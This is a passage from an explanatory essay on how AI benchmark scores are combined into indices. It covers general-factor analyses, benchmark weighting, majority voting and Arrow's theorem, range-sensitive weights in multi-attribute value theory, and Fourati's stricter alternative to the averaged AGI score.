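The factor p(1 − p) depends on modelling choices that the data barely settle. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve. With the straight line and equal slopes, one point offsets one point anywhere between the two cut-offs, so the figure of 5.3 disappears. It would also disappear if the fit kept the S-curve but treated each score as a count of right and wrong answers, provided the benchmarks had the same number of questions.

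### Choosing benchmarks is a way of choosing weights

People still choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any questions. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested how much such duplication matters, using developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They duplicated existing benchmarks and their scores, then refitted a similar statistical model with equal weights. Configurations moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. When they gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, the average fell to 0.63.

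Two places out of 354 is a small change, but the test covers only exact copies. A field that attracts many benchmark builders, as programming does, gains influence on the index as they add tests, and each new test adds some new information as well as weight. Nobody can tell from the fit alone how much programming should count.

### Does AI ability have one dimension?

A single ability describes a model fairly if it predicts the model's separate scores and the errors look random. Ho and colleagues' predictions were rather accurate, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and better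 on GeoBench.

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac looked for a similar general factor in 591 language models on 12 tests. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that they found a strong one, which accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence.

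Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the factor has weakened over time. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. In that last period, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

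The fall to 64% is weak evidence, since four models can differ in at most three independent directions and almost any result is possible with so few. Krakauer himself says the data cannot confirm a second factor. With all 22 models pooled, the first component captured 93%, partly because newer models are better at everything. After he removed the effect of release date, it captured 81%, so one dimension was still dominant.

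He also removed the first component from the scores and correlated what remained, this time with five benchmarks and 19 models. Most of the correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When a component weights five tests almost equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, so their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the tests measure. Individual pairs differed widely from this average. Harder mathematics and science questions were positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (0.53), while school arithmetic and the science questions were negatively correlated (−0.80).

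Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used more and newer benchmarks. The first component captured only about half the variation in scores. The second, which was of borderline statistical significance, contrasted computer-use and office tasks with vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 had the lowest. Filling in the many missing scores required guesswork, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

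The post offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. The author takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. If one ability governs everything, a low score among high ones is mostly noise, and letting the high scores offset it is statistically sound. If the abilities are separate, the low score reflects a real gap that the index hides.

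### Why weights matter little when scores rise together

High correlations also explain why disputes over weights often change rankings less than people expect. Take two composites of coding, mathematics and translation scores, with equal spread on each test. One gives coding a weight of 0.6 and the other two tests 0.2 each, while the other gives the 0.6 to translation. If the three tests are unrelated, the composites correlate at 0.64. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the correlation between the composites is

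(0.28(1 − r) + r) / (0.44(1 − r) + r)

where 0.28 comes from multiplying the two sets of weights together and 0.44 from multiplying either set by itself. With r = 0.73 the result is 0.95. A model that is good at coding is then usually good at translation too, so it hardly matters which test gets the large weight.

The 0.73 is the median rank correlation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which compares how pairs of benchmarks order the models that took both. According to the page, benchmarks covering many years of models show higher correlations. Almost any test ranks a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Buyers usually choose among current models, on which benchmarks may agree less. Across Krakauer's last four models, the average correlation was 0.43, which would reduce the 0.95 to 0.87.

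High correlations mean only that few existing models have profiles uneven enough to benefit from the rates at which gains on one task offset failures on another. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index value even if it is very capable in its field. The index can just as easily overrate a model with an unusual weakness.

### Counting wins

In a majority ranking, one model beats another if it has the better result on more benchmarks. The method uses no scales, slopes or curves. If the benchmarks have weights, each benchmark's weight is the number of votes that go to the model that did better on it.

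Munda and Nardo favour rules of this kind because votes, unlike scores, have no units, so their weights can express importance. If translation has more than half the votes, a model that is worse at translation than another will rank below it, however well it codes.

However, the rule is not very sensitive to the weights. With three tests and no weight of 0.5 or more, a model that beats another on any two tests ranks above it. Weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 therefore produce the same ranking as equal weights, and changing them has no effect until one reaches 0.5.

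Majority votes can also contradict one another. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the following case among published results for formal logic questions. The voters are three measures of performance on one set of questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

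Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and answers. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model a buyer picks, another beats it by two votes to one. Choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes does not help, because three rankings tie.

### Arrow's theorem and its exceptions

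The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no other way of combining rankings removes the difficulty entirely. Applied to benchmarks, a reasonable rule should turn any set of rankings into one consistent ranking. It should place model A above model B whenever every benchmark does. Its order of A and B should depend only on how the benchmarks order those two models, and it should not always copy the same benchmark. With three or more models and at least two benchmarks, no rule meets all four requirements.

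Majority voting gives no consistent ranking when the pairwise results form a cycle. Averaging each model's ranks always gives one, but adding a model can change the order of the others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on a set of history questions by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although the results of those three models had not changed.

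Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of the models on each test. It doesn't cover a weighted sum of scores on fixed scales, because the sum also uses the sizes of the differences between models. Such a sum must therefore allow differences on one test to offset differences on another.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases in which majority voting works after all. They tested three conditions, each of which is enough to rule out cycles (the first two listed here also need an odd number of measures):

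- The models fit along a line on which each measure has a single favourite spot, and models further from it in either direction do worse.
- Any group of three or more models splits into two parts such that every measure places one part wholly above or wholly below the other.
- No two measures disagree about more than one pair of models.

They checked small groups of models on 57 subjects, using three to six measures at a time. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, against 66.64% for random rankings of the same size. Much of that consistency comes from redundancy, because four of the six available measures were slightly different checks of whether an answer was correct. The ranking was always consistent when voting used three of those four, but it was consistent in 80.84% of cases when voting used one accuracy measure, time and length. On OpenML, a separate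 collection of 80 datasets, only four met any of the conditions and 40 gave a consistent ranking.

Majority voting is thus most reliable when the measures nearly agree, which is also when the choice of weights matters least. When the measures conflict, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group in which each model beats every model outside it, then choosing from that shortlist according to the buyer's priorities. In the formal-logic example, the shortlist contains all three models.

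### The size of a failure no longer counts

Y would still have a two-to-one majority over X if it had scored 69 in translation instead of 10, because each test counts as one vote regardless of the margin. Y needed a combined lead of 60 points in coding and mathematics to tie with X on the average, but a one-point lead in each would have been enough for a majority.

Such one-point wins may depend on which questions the test happened to include. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length for cases in which the ranking had been consistent. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

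Under majority ranking, a developer can let its model's score collapse on a test the model will lose anyway and concentrate on close contests, since effort on the lost test would not improve the model's rank. A weighted sum would at least fall with every lost point. Requiring a minimum score on each test would prevent the collapse, but somebody would have to set those minimums by hand.

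## Choosing a model with a multi-attribute value model, and why weights depend on ranges

Setting numbers by hand is less of a problem for a company buying one model for one job than for the maker of a public index. The company doesn't have to suit thousands of readers, and it can work out what an extra point of accuracy is worth to its business. Decision analysts have a standard method for this, multi-attribute value theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976. The method still adds up weighted scores, so gains still offset failures, but the exchange rates come from the buyer's answers to questions about trade-offs. Each weight is meaningful only for the range of levels it covers, so a buyer who changes the range but keeps the weight can choose the wrong model.

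### Value functions and weights

Suppose the company wants a model to answer customers' questions. It cares about accuracy (the share of answers that are correct), the price per thousand answers, and the response time. Decision analysts call such features attributes. These attributes have the same role as the components of an index, though price is not a test result.

Keeney and Raiffa's additive model, as Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) present it in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, gives option a the value

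v(a) = w₁v₁(a₁) + w₂v₂(a₂) + … + wₙvₙ(aₙ)

Here aᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, such as 84% accuracy. The value function vᵢ converts that level to a number between 0, for the worst level in the range, and 1, for the best. The weights sum to 1. A swing from the worst level to the best on attribute i raises the total by wᵢ, so wᵢ measures what that full swing is worth compared with the full swings on the other attributes.

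If accuracy runs from 60% to 90% and the value function is a straight line, 75% has a value of 0.5. The function can also be curved. To find its shape, an analyst asks the buyer for the midvalue, the level that splits the range into two improvements for which the buyer would give up the same amount of something else. A company that would pay the same to go from 60% to 80% as from 80% to 90% has its midvalue at 80%. For that company, a percentage point above 80% is worth twice as much, on average, as a point below.

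One defect of the plain weighted sum is that it treats a fall from 95 to 94 the same as a fall from 11 to 10. Curved value functions remove this defect, and so does the geometric mean. Its logarithm is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so the geometric mean ranks models the same way as an additive value model whose value functions are logarithms. But when every value function runs from 0 to 1, the worst possible result on attribute i lowers a model's total by at most wᵢ, and gains on other attributes can still offset that loss.

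### When a buyer may add

The additive model is valid only if the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others, a condition called mutual preferential independence. For example, if the company would pay $0.20 more per thousand answers for one more point of accuracy when answers arrive in one second, it must be willing to pay the same $0.20 when they arrive in five seconds.

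A weighted sum of accuracy and response time fails if responses can be slow enough. When an answer takes 30 seconds, most customers close the chat before it appears, so the company gains almost nothing from more accuracy. No choice of weights can capture this, because an accuracy point adds the same amount to the sum at every response time. A slow system would therefore get full credit for correct answers that most customers never see.

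A second condition, difference independence, requires that the value of moving between two levels of an attribute not depend on the levels of the other attributes. It matters most when there are only two attributes, because no third attribute can then disturb the trade-off between them. Suppose the company checks every answer and reruns the question whenever the answer is wrong. An inaccurate model needs more runs, so a $1 price cut saves more on that model than on an accurate one, and the company can't simply add the separate values of accuracy and price.

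Buyers can often repair such failures by redefining the attributes. The company could replace accuracy and price with the cost of one correct answer, or accuracy and response time with the share of questions answered correctly within five seconds. It could also reject every model slower than five seconds, a hard constraint that no weight can express, and then apply the additive model to the rest. Customers will wait between one and five seconds, so the trade-off between accuracy and price hardly changes within that range. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) mentions, as one argument for keeping ranges narrow, that an assumption of independence is less likely to be wrong over a short range.

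### Swing weighting and the trade-off method

Analysts have several ways of asking for the weights. With swing weighting, the company would proceed as follows:

1. It sets the ranges, here 60% to 90% for accuracy, $10 to $2 for price and five seconds to one for response time.
2. It imagines a model at the worst level on everything: 60% accurate, $10, five seconds.
3. It decides which one attribute it would most like to move to its best level, and gives that swing 100 points. The price swing saves $8. At $0.20 a point, the accuracy swing is worth $6. If the faster response is worth $2, price comes first.
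4. It rates the other swings against the first, giving 75 points to accuracy and 25 to response time.
5. It divides by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5 for price, 0.375 for accuracy and 0.125 for response time.

A real buyer would seldom have the dollar figures ready, so would judge the swings directly. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) describes a version for groups in which each member spreads 100 points over the attributes. Members with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on the order of the attributes, then averages the weights.

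The trade-off method derives weights from pairs of options that the buyer finds equally good. Suppose the company compares two imaginary models that both take five seconds. The first is 90% accurate and costs $10. The second is 60% accurate, and the company lowers its price from $10 until it finds the two models equally good. The company values a point of accuracy at $0.20, so this happens at $4, which has a value of (10 − 4)/8 = 0.75 on the price scale. Everything else is at its worst level and adds nothing, so the weight of accuracy must be 0.75 times the weight of price. The company also finds a one-second response at $10 as good as a five-second response at $8, so the weight of response time is 0.25 times that of price. Since the weights sum to 1, they are again 0.5 for price, 0.375 for accuracy and 0.125 for response time. Munda and Nardo accept this kind of procedure as the only sound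 way to weight a sum.

A perfectly consistent buyer gets the same weights from both methods, but real people often don't. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people weighted attributes for nuclear waste sites using four methods. The trade-off method had the worst internal consistency. Swing weights were more consistent, but weights from "pricing out", in which people state how much money each change is worth, agreed better with those from managers at the US Department of Energy.

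One source of error in the trade-off method is the starting point. If the company begins at $10 and stops at $5 when it should have gone on to $4, it values 30 points of accuracy at $5, or about $0.17 each. Sun and colleagues call this anchoring and tested for it with 336 people choosing between apartments. The weights shifted significantly depending on which attribute people had to adjust. Asking for comparisons with both the most and the least important attribute, and then fitting weights to all the answers, reduced the bias.

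### The range rule

Let Rᵢ be the length of the range on attribute i in its natural units, such as 30 percentage points or $8. With straight-line value functions, one natural unit of i adds wᵢ/Rᵢ to the total. One unit of i therefore offsets

(wᵢ/Rᵢ) / (wⱼ/Rⱼ)

units of j. When both ranges have the same length, this reduces to wᵢ/wⱼ, the exchange rate for scores on a common scale.

The buyer's willingness to trade accuracy for money does not change because the list of models has changed. The exchange rate must therefore stay the same, and when a range shrinks, its weight has to shrink with it. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the correction. If the new range of attribute 1 is worth T times the old one, and the other ranges stay as they were, the new weight is

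Tw₁ / (Tw₁ + 1 − w₁)

For a straight-line value function, T is simply the new length divided by the old.

Now suppose the remaining models all respond equally fast, so only accuracy and price matter. The swings in accuracy and price are worth $6 and $8, which makes their weights 0.43 and 0.57. Model A is 88% accurate and costs $8. Model B is 84% accurate and costs $6. B is the better buy, because A's four extra points are worth $0.80 to the company and cost $2.

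Then the company drops every model below 80% accuracy and resets the accuracy scale to run from 80% to 90%, leaving the price scale at $2 to $10. The accuracy range is a third of its old length, so T is one third. The accuracy swing is now worth $2 and the price swing $8, so the weights must become 0.20 for accuracy and 0.80 for price.

| Accuracy range | Weights (accuracy, price) | Price of one accuracy point | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
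|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90% | 0.43, 0.57 | $0.20 | 0.54 | 0.63 | B |
| 80% to 90%, old weights | 0.43, 0.57 | $0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 | A |
| 80% to 90%, revised weights | 0.20, 0.80 | $0.20 | 0.36 | 0.48 | B |

Keeping the old weights triples the implied value of an accuracy point, from $0.20 to $0.60. A's extra accuracy costs $0.50 a point, so the choice switches to A even though the company values accuracy no more than before. The same mistake can also leave the choice unchanged. If the company sets both scales to span only A and B and keeps the old weights, the implied value of a point is $0.375 and B wins again.

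Min-max normalisation across whichever models happen to be in a table carries the same risk if the weights stay fixed. Artificial Analysis avoids it in AA-Briefcase by using a fixed scale.

### Weights from a reference gap

Some benchmarks use a formula to set weights from ranges. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests large AI models as researchers. Each model has 24 hours to improve a small AI agent, by training the agent's model or by rewriting its harness, the code that connects a model to its tools. *CoEvoBench* then scores the improved agent on five benchmarks and combines the results in a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the agent's starting score and the score of a reference system, a ready-made version of the same model with a better harness.

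The last two columns below follow from the gaps. The first target model is Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The second is the smaller MiniCPM5-2B-Base, which has its own gaps and therefore its own weights.

| Benchmark | Start to reference, first model | Weight, first model | Telecom points offset by one point, first model | Same, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.40 to 29.25 | 25.18% | 3.41 | 2.57 |
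| TB-Lite (terminal tasks) | 2.50 to 46.48 | 16.52% | 2.24 | 4.43 |
| AppWorld (using applications) | 0 to 33.33 | 21.80% | 2.95 | 6.02 |
| τ²-bench Telecom (customer service) | 0.56 to 98.89 | 7.39% | 1 | 1 |
| BFCL-V4 (tool use and memory) | 1.83 to 26.79 | 29.11% | 3.94 | 2.74 |

This gives the benchmarks equal swing weights in the additive value model. Closing the whole gap on any one of them counts for one fifth of the total. Taking an agent from almost complete failure to almost complete success on Telecom is worth as much as taking it from 2% to 27% on BFCL-V4, so one point on BFCL-V4 offsets 3.94 points on Telecom.

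Probably no one chose that trade-off. Xiao and colleagues explain the formula by noting that, with this average, the share of the total gap that a researcher closes equals the mean of the shares it closes on the five benchmarks. They chose to treat the gaps equally, and the trade-off followed from the reference system's results. If the reference had scored 50 on BFCL-V4 instead of 26.79, one point there would have offset about two Telecom points. Changing the target model also changes the trade-offs. One AppWorld point offsets 0.87 points on SWE-bench Verified for the first model and 2.34 for the second, though the tests and users' needs are the same.

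The formula also counts gains past the reference. The agents that GPT-6 Astra improved scored 37.91% on AppWorld, closing 114% of the gap to the reference, but closed only half the gap on TB-Lite. Its total share of the gap closed was 83%. Capping each benchmark's share at 100% would lower the total to 80%, so the surplus on AppWorld offsets part of the shortfall on TB-Lite.

The formula is still a reasonable choice for measuring research skill. A plain average would let Telecom dominate, because scores there can move by almost 100 points. Astra led Claude Opus 5 by 38 points on Telecom and by 11 on BFCL-V4. In the published average, the Telecom lead adds 2.8 points and the BFCL-V4 lead adds 3.3. In a plain average, Telecom would supply 7.6 of the 10.9 points separating the two models. The five researchers finish in the same order under both averages, on both target models. A telephone company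 choosing a help-desk agent would have no reason to accept either average's trade-off rates between benchmarks.

### Whether people adjust their weights

The range rule is easy to derive, but Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt doubted that people follow it. They asked 24 psychology students to rate five apartments and five sites for liquefied natural gas plants, each described by six attributes. The students gave the least important attribute 10 points and rated the others as multiples of it, with explicit instructions to take the ranges into account. Then the experimenters changed one range in each problem, and the students assigned all the weights again. For example, burglaries near the apartments ran from 0 to 15 a year in one version and from 0 to 20 in the other.

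Twenty of the students followed the instructions, which gave 40 revised weights. Only 48% of these moved in the right direction, and one was exactly right. The errors had little practical effect, because in 37 of the 40 cases the students' weights picked the same best option as the correct ones. But the experiment mostly called for small changes in weight, so it was not a severe test of the students or the method.

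A second experiment, with 69 students, called for a larger change in the importance weights. The students considered three cars that differed only in fuel economy and weight. Fuel economy ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon and was twice as important as the car's weight. Then an invention doubled every car's mileage, which doubled the range and should have raised the ratio of the importance weights from 2:1 to 4:1. The experimenters asked 34 students whether the importance weights should change; 24 said no, and five gave the correct new weights. They told the other 35 that a change was necessary, but only seven adjusted the importance weights in the right direction. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt admit that the wording for this second group may have been confusing.

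They suspected that the word "importance" was part of the problem. People can say that money matters more to them than comfort before they have seen any options, perhaps because they have a plausible range in mind. They then see no reason to revise that statement when a particular list of options changes.

In later experiments, people adjusted their weights to attribute ranges too little, if at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested direct ratios of importance and a regression that infers weights from people's overall ratings. People adjusted too little with both methods, but the shortfall was smaller with the regression. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Direct importance weights did not change with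 the range, while swing and trade-off weights changed less than the theory requires.

Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index of range sensitivity, which measures how far the ratio of one weight to the sum of the others has moved towards its correct new value. The index is 0 if people don't change the weights and 1 if they adjust them fully. In the purchase above, the ratio for accuracy starts at 0.75 and should fall to 0.25, so a company with an index of r would price an accuracy point at 0.60 − 0.40r dollars. The table applies the values that Monat collected from the two studies.

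| Adjustment | Index | Price of one accuracy point | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0.60 | A |
| Direct importance weights, Fischer | 0.12 | $0.55 | A |
| Mean, von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.34 | $0.46 | B |
| Swing weights, Fischer | 0.62 | $0.35 | B |
| Trade-off weights, Fischer | 0.63 to 0.78 | $0.35 to $0.29 | B |
| Full | 1 | $0.20 | B |

A company that used swing weights would choose the right model here, but it would still overvalue accuracy by about three quarters and could choose the wrong one if the models were more closely matched.

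It is uncertain how well these results apply to purchases of AI. Monat reports that Beattie and Baron found no range sensitivity in five out of six experiments. The exception measured leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales that participants could not relate to anything they knew. Many buyers have the same difficulty with benchmark scores, and may judge them by the range they are shown. However, Yeung and Soman found more range sensitivity when attributes were easier to evaluate.

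Teaching experience agrees with most of the experiments. Parnell and Trainor, who taught systems engineering at the US Military Academy, found that students say they understand swing weights and then go back to weighting by importance. Their remedy is a grid with importance along one side and range of variation along the other, so placing an attribute requires considering both. Parnell and two colleagues used it to weight 40 attributes of about 100 army bases for a 2005 review of closures. They filled in the grid before they had the data, then moved an attribute to a higher row if the bases varied more on it than expected, or to a lower row if they varied less.

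### Fixed scales

Monat proposes changing the scales rather than people's weights. He calls a scale local if it runs from the worst to the best available option, and global if it runs from a level the buyer would call terrible to one the buyer would call excellent, whether or not any option reaches either level. With global scales, the buyer can state the importance of each attribute once and keep the same weights for every shortlist.

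His example is a choice between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, for a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7. On a local scale, the $200 difference spans the full range of price scores. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7 points out of 10 although it is worst or joint worst on every other attribute. It still wins narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94, when the weights have a sensitivity index of 0.62. On a global scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score between 4.9 and 5.1, and the Accord, the best car on the other attributes, wins easily.

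Monat then gave 42 students and staff a similar choice and had each use both methods. With global scales and importance weights, everyone ranked the Accord first and the Saturn ahead of the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, 98% still put the Accord first, but 14% put the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn. In a second experiment, with televisions, 23% reversed the order that Monat expected, and in a third, with guitars, the methods hardly differed. In the car experiment, prices ranged over only $200, yet the median swing weight on price was 0.33 among people whose ranking changed with the method, compared with 0.11 among the rest. This supports his diagnosis that people reduce the weight too little when the range is small.

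The experiments are weaker evidence for the remedy. Monat designed them with close prices and a heavy weight on price, the conditions under which local scales do worst, and he decided which answer was right. The Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the Saturn, equal in performance, and slightly worse on fuel economy and style, so someone who prefers it may want to save the $100.

The theoretical objection is that importance has no defined unit. Parnell and Trainor, who were not replying to Monat, write that "there is no mathematical definition of importance weights". A global scale does not solve this, because people's ranges differ. In Monat's car experiment, the price that people called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If two buyers both give price a weight of 0.3, but one has a range of $10,000 and the other a range of $40,000, a dollar counts four times as much for the first. That is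 correct only if each buyer had their full range in mind when stating the weight. Monat thinks that people do this subconsciously, but says this still needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat answers that they never asked people for their global extremes, so the ranges they studied were local.

Using swing weights on a global scale does not count the range twice under the additive model, although Monat also doubts the practice because it seems to do so. The value function measures how far along the range an option lies, the weight measures what the whole range is worth, and the sum needs both wherever the ends are. Monat reports that several groups of analysts had already combined global scales with swing weights, including Trainor and Parnell in a study of how many people it takes to operate a rocket system.

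The company could do the same by fixing its ranges at 60% to 90% and $2 to $10 before it sees any offers, and asking its swing questions over those ranges. The exchange rate would then stay at $0.20 even if the shortlist changed. Once only A and B are left, the company doesn't need scales. A costs $2 more and is four points more accurate, so the company only has to decide whether a point of accuracy is worth $0.50.

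## The AGI score and the dispute over averaging ten abilities

A company buying a model for its help desk can work out what a point of accuracy is worth because it knows the job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for a machine about as broadly capable as a person, is not tied to a particular job, so no buyer can say how much skill at mathematics should make up for a missing memory. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, is the best-known attempt at an AGI score. It adds up scores for ten mental abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 57% and its predecessor GPT-4 scores 27%.

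Those are still the latest official figures. In August 2026 the project's website listed no newer model, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still used the ability scores from the 2025 table. The strongest current systems therefore have no official AGI score, and the argument over how to combine the ten abilities is based on the profiles of two older models.

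### Ten abilities, a tenth each

The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades from the results of human mental tests. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* explains that psychologist Kevin McGrew's standard version lists 16 broad abilities. The AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and draws its ten from the rest. McGrew is one of the definition's 33 authors.

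An AGI is a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across ten abilities. Graders test each ability by giving the system tasks adapted from human tests. The table shows the published results for each ability, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions about a document | 60 | 100 |
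| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a hidden rule | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just heard | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Naming many uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 40 |
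| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Fourati, whose objection to the total is discussed below, gives GPT-5 a total of 58%. If the other nine scores are the same, its working memory score must be 50 instead of 40. The recalculations in this section use his version of the scores so that they can be compared with his results.

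With equal weights, a point gained on one ability offsets a point lost on any other. Gains and losses also offset each other among the narrower skills, whose weighted scores are added to give the score for each ability. GPT-5 earns all 4 percentage points available for recognising speech and none of the 4 available for avoiding hallucinations, so the first result fully offsets the second in the total.

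Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to favour breadth, but they call other weightings reasonable and describe the total as a convenience that could mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage, which would suffer from "amnesia" however good its other abilities were. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. That comparison is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which a weak ability lowers the total by the same amount whether or not other abilities depend on it.

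The conflict is smaller than it looks at the top of the scale. No ability can contribute more than 10 percentage points, so a system reaches a total of 100% only with full marks in all ten. At that level the sum is a conjunctive rule, and nothing can offset anything. Offsetting enters as soon as the total falls short. If the total is T, the lowest ability score could be as low as

100 − 10 × (100 − T)

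or zero, whichever is higher. A total of 99% guarantees at least 90 on every ability and a total of 95% guarantees at least 50. A total of 90% or less guarantees nothing about any single one. The score thus gives a strict answer to whether a system is an AGI, and a very loose one to how near it has come, which is what people mostly quote it for.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, credits the AGI score's definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that a system cannot pass by excelling on a favourable subset. That is correct, but a system can still reach 57% in this way. GPT-5 gets 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

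### Averaging over degrees of strictness

Fourati objects that the sum lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. He wants a score that measures "coherent sufficiency", meaning competence in every essential ability with no crippling gap. He uses the generalised mean, in which strengths make up less for weaknesses as the exponent p falls.

He doesn't choose one exponent. He calculates the mean Mₚ for every p from −1 to 1 and then averages the results:

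AUC = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, with p running from −1 to 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve shows how the score falls as the rule gets stricter. A system with equal scores on every ability has a flat curve, so its AUC equals its plain average. If the scores are uneven, the curve drops to the left. GPT-5 has an AUC of 24% and a plain average of 58%, while GPT-4 has an AUC of 7% and a plain average of 27%.

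Several of Fourati's reasons for a stricter rule come from human psychology. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, and limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning. Only the second reason bears directly on whether strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. Two abilities may be correlated because of a shared cause such as schooling, even if neither can replace or limit the other. IQ tests also add up subtest scores, but this does little harm because few people have profiles as uneven as GPT-5's. The better argument for a stricter rule in AI is this unevenness, with full marks in mathematics and a zero in memory.

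### What the zero does

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so every mean with p at or below 0 would be zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, the floor, and GPT-5's results in that range depend on its size. The formula he prints uses a floor of one millionth of a point, which would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 9.9. His published 16 comes from using scores as fractions of 1, where one millionth is 0.0001%.

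Neither number has much to do with GPT-5. The other nine scores are ordinary and the tenth is the floor, so the geometric mean is

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 50 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30 × floor)^(1/10)

Each tenfold increase in the floor multiplies the geometric mean by the tenth root of 10, about 1.26, so raising the floor from 0.0001% to 1% raises the mean from 16 to 39. Fourati suggests that the floor can represent the least competence a test can detect, but the published scores are much coarser than 0.0001%. They are rounded to whole percentage points of the total, which are steps of 10 points on each ability's own scale. If a zero could stand for any score up to half a step, or 5%, the geometric mean could be as high as 46.

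The table shows GPT-5's score at five exponents with the published floor, with a floor of 1%, and with memory storage raised to 30. Fourati also simulates the last case, under the label "GPT-6?".

| Exponent p | Floor of 0.0001% | Floor of 1% | Memory storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 58 | 58 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 52 | 58 |
| 0 (geometric) | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 21 | 53 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0 | 9 | 50 |
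| AUC | 24 | 36 | 55 |

Raising memory storage from 0 to 30 lifts the arithmetic mean by 3 points, the geometric mean by about 40 and the AUC by 31. Fourati presents this as evidence that modest improvements in the weakest ability can greatly improve coherence. But the first point of memory storage adds 24 points to the geometric mean, and the next 29 add only 16. A developer aiming to raise the geometric mean would do best to lift memory storage just above zero, barely enough to recall one item in a hundred, and users would hardly notice the change.

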